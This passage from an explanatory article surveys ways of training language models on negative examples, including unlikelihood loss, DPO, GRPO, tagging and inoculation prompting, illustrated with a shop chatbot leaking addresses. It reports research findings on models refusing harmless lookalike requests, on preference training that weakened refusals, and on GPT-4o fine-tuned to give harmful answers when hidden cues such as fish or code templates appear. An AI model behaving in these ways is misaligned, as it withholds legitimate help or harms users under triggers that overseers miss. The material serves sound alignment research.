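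Later researchers moved toward comparing whole replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) compared its method against older ones, including unlikelihood. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapted the Cringe loss to pairs of better and worse replies. This version outperformed direct preference optimization on an instruction-following test, and repeated rounds of training were important to the result. For pretraining, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) got the best results by labelling text with a score for how acceptable it was.

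### Deciding which words are to blame

Suppose the shop marks this reply as bad: "I'm sorry about the delay. She lives at 14 Alder Road." Only the second sentence breaks the rule, but if the developer lists every token, the unlikelihood loss penalizes the apology too. It may even penalize the apology more, because it pushes each token down in proportion to the token's probability. A predictable word such as "delay" could get a large push, while "She", where the reply goes wrong, gets a small one.

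Penalising the address causes a different problem. When the customer's record is in the prompt and the model has written "She lives at", "14 Alder Road" is highly probable, so the penalty pushes its probability down strongly. That could make the model worse at copying addresses from records, which it has to do when a customer asks for her own.

When He and Glass trained a chatbot against "i hate you", "i" and "you" also became less likely in ordinary conversation, so they exempted the most common words and penalized only "hate". In another experiment, they penalized replies that the chatbot used too often, such as "I don't know". Every penalized reply ended with the token that marks the end of a sentence, so the model learned not to stop and began to ramble. Reducing the penalty on that token to a tenth fixed this, but removing the penalty made the replies extremely short.

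A list of common words is a crude fix, because harmless words can also be rare. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) examines wrong answers to mathematics problems and estimates how much penalizing each token would reduce the probability of correct answers. Many of the most damaging tokens to penalize were correct terms, such as "odd" and "prime". A wrong solution can contain a lot of correct mathematics, so penalizing the whole solution also makes the correct one less likely.

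Several recent methods try to locate the fault. *Pivot-SD* (2026) applies the unlikelihood loss only at selected "pivot" tokens in a failed answer. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a whole reply and training raises or lowers the probability of its tokens based on the score. *Know When to Stop* (2026) rewards the steps before the first error and penalizes everything after it. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares the model's probability for each token in its reply with and without the information used to check the reply, and puts most of the penalty on tokens whose probabilities change. If a database query is wrong only in its choice of column, most of the penalty should fall on the column name.

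*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) instead identifies the words that most affect the score from a reward model, a network trained to rate replies. One reply wrongly listed rainforest precipitation as "Tap water", and the method penalized "water" more heavily, which is near the mistake, "Tap".

*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more credit to some tokens in good answers but penalizes every token in a bad answer equally. This ensures that the penalty covers the fault, but it also causes the damage to harmless words that He and Glass had to repair.

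### Where the lost probability goes

Other replies gain whatever probability F loses. Suppose that, for the model that prefers to leak, the second alternative, with probability 0.02, is instead another leak, G, which gives only the street name. If the developer penalizes only F, one step reduces F's probability from 0.90 to 0.66 but more than doubles G's, to 0.043.

Adding G to the list doesn't necessarily solve this. Welleck and colleagues give each bad token its own term in the loss, and F's term pushes G up more strongly than G's own term pushes it down. G's logit therefore rises by 0.16, even though the developer has listed it as bad. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives this effect in general and shows that the loss also raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, which are neither correct nor listed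 as bad.

One fix is to penalize the total probability of the listed tokens in a single term, as *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* does. Each listed token's logit then falls by that token's own probability, so G's falls by 0.02. G's probability still rises at first because F's falls so much, but A's rises by a larger proportion.

Jiang and colleagues' fix is a contrastive loss that compares each bad token with the correct next token and leaves the logits of irrelevant tokens unchanged. When they tested GPT-2 with greedy decoding, 50.9 percent of four-token sequences were repeats after imitation training. Training with both of Welleck and colleagues' penalties reduced this to 14.4 percent, and the contrastive loss reduced it to 0.8 percent, slightly below the human rate of 1.1 percent. When human raters compared only texts with little repetition, they had no significant preference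 between the two methods. The contrastive loss also raised perplexity on short passages from 26 to 64, so its advantage depends on how much repetition matters.

This repair requires a correct token for each bad one, which a labelled leak doesn't provide. The Cringe loss avoids this requirement by drawing the alternative from the model's own predictions. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the model is already good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. After "She lives at", the most probable alternatives to "14" may be "Alder" or "number", in which case the loss would raise the probability of leaking the address in another way.

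### Violations that nobody listed

A penalty on one fault may do little to reduce a related one. When Li and colleagues penalized repetition within replies to questions about Wikipedia topics, copying from the source text fell only from 44.1 to 42.6 percent. When they penalized copying instead, repetition rose from 1.4 to 3.7 percent. Training with both penalties reduced both faults, but it reduced copying less than the copying penalty did alone.

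If a rule can be written as a program, the program can generate the bad outputs to penalize. *NSL-MT* (2025) trains translation models on correct translations and adds three to five automatically generated grammar mistakes for each one. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* works on models that turn sentences into a formal language, where a program can check whether each next token is legal. At each position, it tests the model's 32 most probable next tokens and penalizes the illegal ones. These are the illegal tokens the model is most likely to produce, and the loss affects them most. The paper also describes a version that removes illegal tokens before calculating the imitation loss. The loss then has no effect on those tokens, so the model doesn't learn to avoid them and still needs the filter when it is in use.

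In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) replace the list with a score for the whole text. They reward GPT-2 for avoiding repeated phrases, and alternate this with imitation and the sequence-level penalty. Repetition under greedy decoding fell from 5.6 percent without the reward to between 0.5 and 0.9 percent with it, depending on the settings. They suggest using a classifier's score in the same way to reduce toxicity, where listing the bad outputs would be difficult.

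A repeated phrase is easy to detect automatically, but a leaked address isn't, because the same words are permitted when the right customer is asking. To use a score or a classifier to find leaks it hadn't listed, the shop would first need a detector that can tell leaks from permitted answers.

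## Training on preferred and rejected outputs

A shop that can't list every phrase that would leak private information may still be able to judge replies in pairs. A supervisor who sees an agent's refusal next to a draft that gives out an address can immediately pick the better one. A preference loss trains the model on such pairs by raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

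### From comparisons to a loss

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the comparisons in two stages. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices. They assume that a person prefers reply A to reply F with probability σ(r(A) − r(F)), where r is the reward for a reply and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). They then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was after imitation training.

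*Direct Preference Optimization* shows that developers can skip the reward model. The model that does best under this objective gives each reply a probability π proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for all replies to one prompt and so cancels in any comparison between two of them. Substituting this into the formula for people's choices gives the DPO loss:

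−log σ( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(F)/π_ref(F)] ).

Its gradient is

−β w (∇ log π(A) − ∇ log π(F)),

where w = σ(β log[π(F)/π_ref(F)] − β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)]). The weight w starts at one half. It approaches 1 if the model comes to favor F more than the reference model did, and 0 as the gap widens in A's favor. A version without this weight can make the model's text degenerate, according to the same paper.

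### One step on A, B and F

If each reply is again a single token whose logit can move freely, the softmax sum cancels from log π(A) − log π(F), leaving only the difference between the two logits. A DPO step of size 1 therefore raises A's logit by βw, lowers F's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. The table compares this step with the earlier losses, and with plain minimization of log p(F), for a model that gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.08 and F 0.02. For DPO, β is 0.1. The last column gives the change in F's logit if F's probability were 0.0001 instead.

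| Training step | A's logit | B's logit | F's logit | F's probability after | F's logit, if F is at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating A | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.0180 | −0.0001 |
| Unlikelihood loss on F | +0.018 | +0.002 | −0.02 | 0.0193 | −0.0001 |
| DPO, A over F | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.0182 | −0.05 |
| Minimizing log p(F) | +0.90 | +0.08 | −0.98 | 0.0033 | −1.00 |

Imitation and unlikelihood training barely push down a rare leak, but DPO pushes down a leak with probability 0.0001 just as hard as one with probability 0.02. Unlike imitation, DPO also doesn't push down the harmless reply B.

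The push fades slowly when β is small. With β at 0.1, w falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only when F has become about 3.5 billion times less likely, relative to A, than it was in the reference model. With β at 1, a ninefold drop is enough.

The DPO loss depends only on how probable A is relative to F. If A's probability halved while F's fell to a hundredth of its starting value, the loss would go down, even though the model would give the good reply less often. This happens in real networks, but it can't happen if each logit can be adjusted independently, because then a DPO step always makes A more probable.

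### Pushing down what is already unlikely

Real preferred and rejected replies soon diverge. Only the rejected reply has a token after "She lives at", so no preferred token offsets the penalty on "14". At that position, DPO has the same effect as minimizing log p, scaled by βw.

Because log p has no lower bound, minimizing it never stops lowering the probability of F, and the freed probability goes mainly to the outputs that were already most likely. In the example, one step raises A from 0.90 to 0.96 but lowers B from 0.08 to 0.04, even though B does not appear in the loss. If the reply at 0.90 were instead another leak, such as the street name alone, and the polite refusal were at 0.08, the same step would make that leak more likely and halve the probability of the refusal.

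Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the penalized output becomes less likely and the most likely of the remaining outputs becomes more likely. The other outputs tend to lose probability, especially if the most likely one already had a high probability. The effect is worst when the penalized output was already very unlikely, which is also where the log p penalty is strongest. The unlikelihood loss pushes in the same direction, but its push is multiplied by p/(1 − p), or about 0.02 in this case, so it causes little squeezing when the penalized output is rare.

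To see whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models with DPO on fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers and tracked the probability of many other answers to the same questions. The rejected answers became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred answers and paraphrases of both. To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers fed each model the preferred answer word by word and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each point. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, although nobody had chosen those tokens as good answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this increase may explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

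Their counterintuitive remedy was to train a model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers before applying DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer so unlikely when DPO began to penalize them. Before DPO, this model lost slightly to one that had imitated only preferred answers, winning 47 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent, or 60 percent with Claude as the judge. However, the rejected answers in these datasets were mostly decent. For the shop, the same procedure would mean teaching the bot to leak addresses and then relying on DPO to undo it, which is much riskier.

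*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that take images as well as text. It traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model was already very unlikely to give. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO's weight on the pair often doesn't shrink enough to suppress the gradient from the rejected answer.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the penalty on log p(F) but damps it. Developers use it for unlearning, which means removing private or harmful information from a model after training, and it needs no preferred replies. Leaving the preferred reply out of the DPO loss gives a loss of this kind:

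−log σ( −β log[π(F)/π_ref(F)] ).

NPO weights the penalty in proportion to σ(β log[π(F)/π_ref(F)]). With β at 1, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001 once F is a thousand times less likely than in the reference model, so training practically stops. With β at 0.1, it is still 0.33 at that point. NPO thus limits how far the penalty lowers F's probability, but what replaces F still depends on the model's existing preferences.

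### When the preferred reply loses too

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of preferred replies while a preference loss decreases. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good replies, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long replies, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token replies. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained three models to imitate the preferred token, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, and lists any tokens with a clearly different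 meaning that became more likely instead.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Different meanings that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

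Training could reverse the model's answer when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. For example, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" and ended up answering "Yes". When the tokens were opposites, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

This happens because of how a model computes logits. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list for each token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected one's, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points that way.

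Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. In an invented example, each token's unembedding is a single number, +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so the training step moves the hidden embedding up by 1. This lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but moving away from a strong "no" also means moving toward "yes". Real unembeddings have thousands of entries, and Razin and colleagues found that the difference between those of two similar tokens often points largely at right angles to the preferred token's unembedding, so the direction of the step has little to do with what that token means.

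For longer replies, the hidden embeddings throughout the reply matter too. Razin and colleagues used their theory to derive a similarity score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). To compute it, they sum the hidden embeddings over each reply, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred replies lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred replies gained probability. Similarity in wording, measured by how many edits would turn one reply into the other, didn't predict the effect.

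### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two replies from each model and used another model to label each reply as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, used a reward model to choose between two replies of the same kind, and did not reward helpfulness.

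DPO made both models less safe. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Both models had already refused most of the requests, so more than 70 percent of the preference pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO penalized the slightly worse refusal in each of these pairs, and probability moved from refusals to compliance.

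Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant replies both had high similarity scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length), DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate fall again. Adding an imitation term for the preferred replies also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on pairs from a separate human-labelled collection, with replies written by various models, caused no displacement.

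These results don't fit well with Ren and Sutherland's account. The models generated the replies themselves, so these were not the improbable outputs that cause the worst squeezing. Similarity between a preferred and a rejected reply can evidently do damage even when neither is improbable.

### Near misses and redundant pairs

Hamdan and Yuret found that their model learned the most from the wrong answers most similar to the right ones, whereas Razin and colleagues had to discard the most similar pairs. One reason for the difference is that many of the discarded pairs weren't near misses, in which one output is permitted and the other forbidden. Two refusals are both permitted, so the model can't learn the rule's boundary by comparing them. Pairs of a refusal and a compliant reply usually had lower similarity scores.

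Hamdan and Yuret also trained on the wrong answers in a separate copy of the model, so penalizing wrong answers couldn't make the right ones less likely. DPO trains a single set of parameters on both the preferred and rejected replies. A near miss may be just as informative in DPO, but penalizing it can also make the preferred reply less likely.

The shop should therefore pair "I can't give that out, but I can pass on a message" with a reply that gives out the address, rather than with a curter refusal. It should also choose leaks that the bot is reasonably likely to produce, because absurd ones cause squeezing. The similarity score could still be high if one language model wrote all the refusals and leaks in the same courteous voice, because the bot might represent them similarly. The shop can check this before training by computing the scores, which takes only one pass over the data.

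### Penalizing the model's own mistakes

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored replies. Two common methods are proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates how much better or worse each token was than expected, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt.

Suppose GRPO samples eight replies to a caller who wants someone else's address. Seven decline and get a reward of 1, and one gives out the address and gets 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the leak −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. If all eight replies decline, every value is zero and the model learns nothing about leaks from that group. If the model leaks once in 10,000 such replies, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a leak.

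The simplest version gives a reward of 1 to every reply except F and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On average, a step lowers F's logit by p(1 − p), where p is F's probability, or 0.0196 in the example. It raises A's logit by 0.018 and B's by 0.0016. This is the unlikelihood step multiplied by 1 − p, so rewarding a model for not leaking is about as weak against a rare leak as the unlikelihood loss is. Dividing by the standard deviation makes F's average drop about seven times larger, at 0.14. A handwritten pair can show the model a leak that it would almost never sample, but penalizing such an improbable output causes squeezing.

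On-policy replies avoid some of that squeezing, because a reply the model has just written is rarely improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that GRPO samples new replies each round and varies the strength of the push from token to token. Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs from the model only once, before training, so the models kept training on comparisons between old replies even as their behavior changed.

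Penalties may work even without good examples. Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning tasks with negative signals only, and Wang and colleagues report that this shifted the models toward better answers that nobody had specified. Squeezing may explain why. If a model's next most likely answer after a wrong one is usually right, taking probability away from the wrong answer helps. In the shop, the same training would work if the bot's next most likely response were to decline, but it would backfire if that response were another way of leaking.

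### How the role of negatives changes during training

A single training step doesn't show what rejected replies contribute over a whole run. Wang and colleagues argue that Ren and Sutherland's analysis can mislead here, because the push from preferred replies may alter or cancel the squeezing. To separate the two effects, they trained a model and recorded its replies to new prompts. They then returned to earlier versions of the model and calculated whether the preferred and rejected parts of the loss would each make those replies more or less likely at the next update.

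NPO uses only rejected text, so the model was given no target replies. The updates still pointed toward its final replies throughout training, as if it had a steady target.

With DPO, the effects of the preferred and rejected replies depended on the prompts. On prompts like those in training, the preferred replies contributed most to the final behavior. On prompts from a different dataset, the preferred replies pushed toward the final behavior early in training while the rejected ones pushed against it, and later the two swapped roles. Wang and colleagues found this in both models they tested. Removing the rejected replies early or the preferred replies late made the final model worse, so each set was useful even while it pushed against the final behavior.

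PPO and GRPO showed no such swap. Good replies always pushed the model toward its final behavior, and bad replies always pushed it away, almost canceling the effect of the good ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the penalty on bad replies keeps the model trying alternatives instead of settling too early on one way of answering.

The test measures movement toward the final model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are better. Still, Wang and colleagues used the findings to change the training. Their version of DPO starts with only the preferred replies and gradually shifts all the weight to the rejected ones. It beat ordinary DPO on a test of instruction following, and adjusting the penalties in PPO and GRPO improved the results of those methods too.

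The DPO finding suggests that rejected replies may matter most in unfamiliar situations, where a rule is hardest to learn from good examples. But the unfamiliar prompts, which came from another dataset, were ordinary requests for help, so an experiment with forbidden requests could have a different result.

### Imitation and penalties on the same task

*Direct Preference Optimization* made an early comparison by training models to summarize forum posts. Further training to imitate only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the model. With DPO, which also trains on the rejected summaries, GPT-4 judged the model's summaries better than human-written ones about 61 percent of the time. However, the experiment tested the quality of the summaries and included no rule that the model could break.

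Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, ran a closer comparison on reasoning. They took a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long solutions and sampled 32 answers from it to each of 2,069 mathematics questions. They trained one copy of the model to imitate only the correct answers, and other copies on the same fixed set of answers with methods that also penalized the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the average over three other tests of mathematics and programming.

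| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of other tests | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.6 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| Imitating correct answers | 62.9 | 65.2 | 64.6 |
| DPO | 69.8 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GRPO on fixed answers | 70.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| TOPR | 69.8 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| BCPG | 70.5 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| BCPG, smaller penalty on correct steps | 72.2 | 67.2 | 68.5 |

TOPR and BCPG also make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Every method that used wrong answers beat imitation on the overall average. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers alone are not enough to improve a model like this one. Their table supports a weaker claim, because imitation fell behind on only one exam, which had 30 questions, and did slightly better than both DPO and the starting model on the other three tests.

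They also suggest a reason for the loss that is largely unrelated to the lack of negative examples. The starting model had probably already learned from a stronger model's solutions to many of the same questions, so imitating its own weaker answers may have overwritten better ones. A fairer test of good examples would use demonstrations better than what the model could already do.

Yang and colleagues' best method treats a wrong answer as a mixture of good and bad steps. Two other models label each step, and the training halves the penalty on steps that both label correct. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to imitate 19,000 solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. It solved 41.7 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 52.8 percent for a model that imitated solutions with correct answers and 10 percent for a standard instruction-trained model of the same size. Evidently,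 most of a failed solution can be worth copying. But a reply that leaks an address isn't, because it breaks the rule however good the rest of it is.

Hounie and colleagues compared SafeDPO, a form of DPO for safety data, with their own method, which sets a requirement for each example and needs no forbidden replies. A model trained with their method refused all held-out harmful requests, while its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent. With SafeDPO, or with a requirement on the average across examples, the win rate fell by 9 percent at the same refusal rate. So preference pairs weren't necessary for reliable refusals here and didn't give the better trade-off. Hounie and colleagues' method does more than imitate good outputs, though, because it explicitly penalizes refusals of harmless requests.

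None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding forbidden replies to good demonstrations of the same rule. Doing so would require training two copies of a model on the same prompts and refusals, including the forbidden replies in the training data of only one copy, and measuring violations and needless refusals in both.

### Refusing harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied needless refusals in models trained by imitation. They mixed 20,000 ordinary demonstrations with 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe refusal. As training went on, the models more often refused both harmful requests and harmless ones that only sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". For a while, the smallest model had about a 10 percent probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

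Models learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones because of the same parameter sharing that lets a demonstration make similar text more likely. Lu and colleagues used a version of Ren and Sutherland's kernel to measure how much training on one request changes the model's response to another. The influence between harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes was high throughout training, so training the model to refuse a harmful request also made it more likely to refuse the lookalikes.

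One remedy is to add the lookalikes to the demonstrations. Lu and colleagues instead propose training the model to separate lookalikes from harmful requests before safety training begins. Using 250 lookalikes and 500 harmful requests, they train the model so that its internal activity in a middle layer is similar for requests of the same kind and dissimilar for requests of different kinds. The pairs that the model confuses most have the most influence on this training. The layers after that one stay fixed. The model then imitates the same demonstrations and refusals as before.

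In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless requests that look harmful which the model answered on OR-Bench, a test whose prompts didn't appear in training. The second is the percentage of harmful requests to which the model responded safely.

| Model | Imitating refusals | Adding lookalikes to the data | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 / 72 | 69 / 77 | 83 / 81 |
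| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 / 95 | 53 / 95 | 71 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 85 / 91 |

The contrastive stage made the models much more willing to answer harmless requests, with little or no loss of safety, but it reduced some of their general ability. Llama-3-8B's score on one science test fell from 56 to 51 percent. For the two larger models, a judge preferred the contrastive versions' ordinary replies less often than those of the versions trained on refusals alone. Adding lookalikes to the data avoided most of these losses, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent.

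Lu and colleagues used labels that marked requests as harmful or harmless. This was an unusual kind of negative information, because the models never trained on a forbidden reply. Imitation had failed to teach the models which requests the refusals applied to, and the labels supplied that information.

Preference training can cause excessive refusals too, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether their contrastive stage would reduce them. Their lookalikes also differ from harmful requests in wording, which the model can use to tell them apart. But a customer and her former husband may both ask the shop's bot for the address on order 5512 in the same words. The bot then has to use what it knows about the caller, so the shop would need contrasting examples that include the whole conversation and the result of the identity check.

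## Showing the model forbidden text with a label or warning

Penalties and preference losses mark a reply as bad through the loss, but a developer could instead mark it in the text. For example, the shop could write leaks into its training conversations, put "Never reply like this:" before each one, and keep the ordinary imitation loss. Web text already includes many bad examples with labels or warnings, such as insecure programs in coding guides and careless emails in privacy courses.

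### Why a warning doesn't make an example negative

Call the warning W and the leak that follows it F. The imitation loss for this text is

−log p(W) − log p(F | W),

where p(F | W) is the probability of the leak once the warning is in the text. Training reduces both terms, so the warning becomes more likely, and so does the leak after it. If the shop replaced the warning with "Here is a perfect reply:", the loss would still raise the probability of F in the same way.

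The shop wants the leak to be rare, with or without a warning. Suppose that after training, the bot opens 30 percent of its replies to a certain kind of caller with the warning, and leaks in 90 percent of those replies. It then leaks in at least 27 percent of its replies to these callers, even if it never leaks without the warning. Training on the leak after the warning may also make the leak more likely without the warning, because the same parameters produce both probabilities.

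The warning might still be useful if the model learned to leak only after it, because the shop could then stop the leaks by making sure the warning never appears. Whether this works depends on who writes the warning when the model is in use, and on how much of the bad behavior spreads to text without one.

### Vulnerable code marked "do not use"

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with different kinds of material about security flaws. Each copy then wrote code for tasks where these flaws are common, such as database queries and logins.

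| Material added to the clean code | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs containing warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions, as in stories about hacking | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

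The experiment let the model trained on warnings write its own warnings, so it doesn't show how often the model would have written vulnerable code if it had been prevented from writing them.

The study has one author and covers small models and a single domain. It doesn't give the number of test prompts, but every rate it reports for vulnerable code is consistent with 30 prompts per condition. If so, the gap between 83.3 and 76.7 percent is two outputs, and the test could have failed to detect a 20-point reduction from the warnings. The apparent benefit of extra secure code, a drop from 16.7 to 10 percent, would also be two outputs. The rise from 16.7 to 76.7 percent is much too large to be chance, so there is good evidence that the warnings failed to prevent the harm, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

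Enkhbayar also examined another small model, Gemma-2-2B, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature linked to running code was about equally active when the model wrote vulnerable code with and without a warning, and much less active for secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a feature that responds to vulnerable code would be active in both cases even if other features represented the warning correctly.

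### Tags that the developer controls

Korbak and colleagues also trained models to imitate labelled bad text, but they labelled the good text too and chose the label themselves when using the model. They call this conditional training.

Developers divide each pretraining document into sentences, or into lines if it is code. An automatic scorer rates each piece, for example for toxicity or for the amount of personal information. If the score is acceptable, the program puts a "good" token in front of the piece, and otherwise a "bad" one. The model then trains on everything, including the tokens, with the ordinary imitation loss. To generate text, the developer supplies the good token and the model continues from there. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that for toxicity and personal information, the program also sets the probability of both tokens to zero during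 generation, so the model can't switch itself to the bad one.

Suppose the shop's agents give the refusal A in 90 percent of calls, the harmless alternative B in 8 percent and the leak F in 2 percent. A model that imitated these calls perfectly without tags would leak 2 percent of the time. If it learned from accurate tags, it would never leak after the good tag, giving A 91.8 percent of the time and B 8.2 percent. After the bad tag, it would always leak. If the scorer mistakenly gave one leak in ten the good tag, the model would leak about 0.2 percent of the time after that tag, so labeling errors limit how well the method can work.

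Deleting the tagged leaks would produce the same probabilities as the good tag. They are worth keeping because the model can learn something else from them, such as how to recognize a leak.

Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the models' text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with tags. The same program chose the tags and scored the text, so some of the improvement may reflect toxicity that the program misses. Filtering out the bad documents also worked well and gave the best results for code style, but it reduced general ability the most on two of the three tasks. The unlikelihood loss worked well against toxicity but only slightly reduced personal information and badly formatted code.

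Tags worked better when they were present from the start. With tags throughout pretraining, the models produced about 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters. The rate was 1.8 when tags were added only for the second half of training and 2.3 when they were added only for the last tenth. Sam and colleagues varied when safety data enters pretraining and likewise found a benefit from introducing it at the beginning or after a fifth of the training.

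A model given the good tag can still produce bad output. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would provoke it, and after ten rounds the tagged models' scores were still getting worse. The form of the label also matters. In experiments with text from 4chan, Li and colleagues trained one comparison model on sentences introduced as toxic or non-toxic posts. Asking it for a non-toxic post reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on a 100-point scale for prompts about demographic groups, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 for prompts chosen because they tend to draw out toxic replies.

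Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that a tagged model has still learned to write the bad text, so anyone who can insert the bad tag can ask for such text. A company that runs the model on its own website can block the tag, but a developer who publishes a model's parameters can't control what other people put in the prompt.

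### When something else becomes the tag

A model can learn to separate good and bad text by any feature that differs between them, even one the developer did not intend as a label. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When one-fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions on other subjects. But fish had become a label for harmful text, so when a user said they felt bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip.

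Adding good examples can hide this problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, it misbehaved less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template, which resembled the insecure code, it misbehaved 25 percent of the time. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. These models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt contained code-related cues.

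These results are also relevant to inoculation prompting, in which developers who have to train on bad behavior add an instruction that asks for it or permits it, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The instruction is meant to explain the behavior, so that the model is less likely to behave badly without it. Like a warning, the instruction adds context to a bad example, but the imitation loss still makes the example more likely.

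Dubiński and colleagues confirm that inoculation prompting prevents misbehavior on standard tests. But prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction can bring the misbehavior back, even when they mean the opposite. The effect was smaller but still present when the training text came from the model itself or included reasoning. These models had learned to associate a kind of prompt with a kind of answer better than they had learned what the prompt meant.

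The same thing could happen in the shop if every labelled leak involved a caller claiming to be the customer's husband. The bot might behave well in every other test but leak when someone mentions a husband. Varying the callers in both the good and bad examples would make that shortcut less useful.

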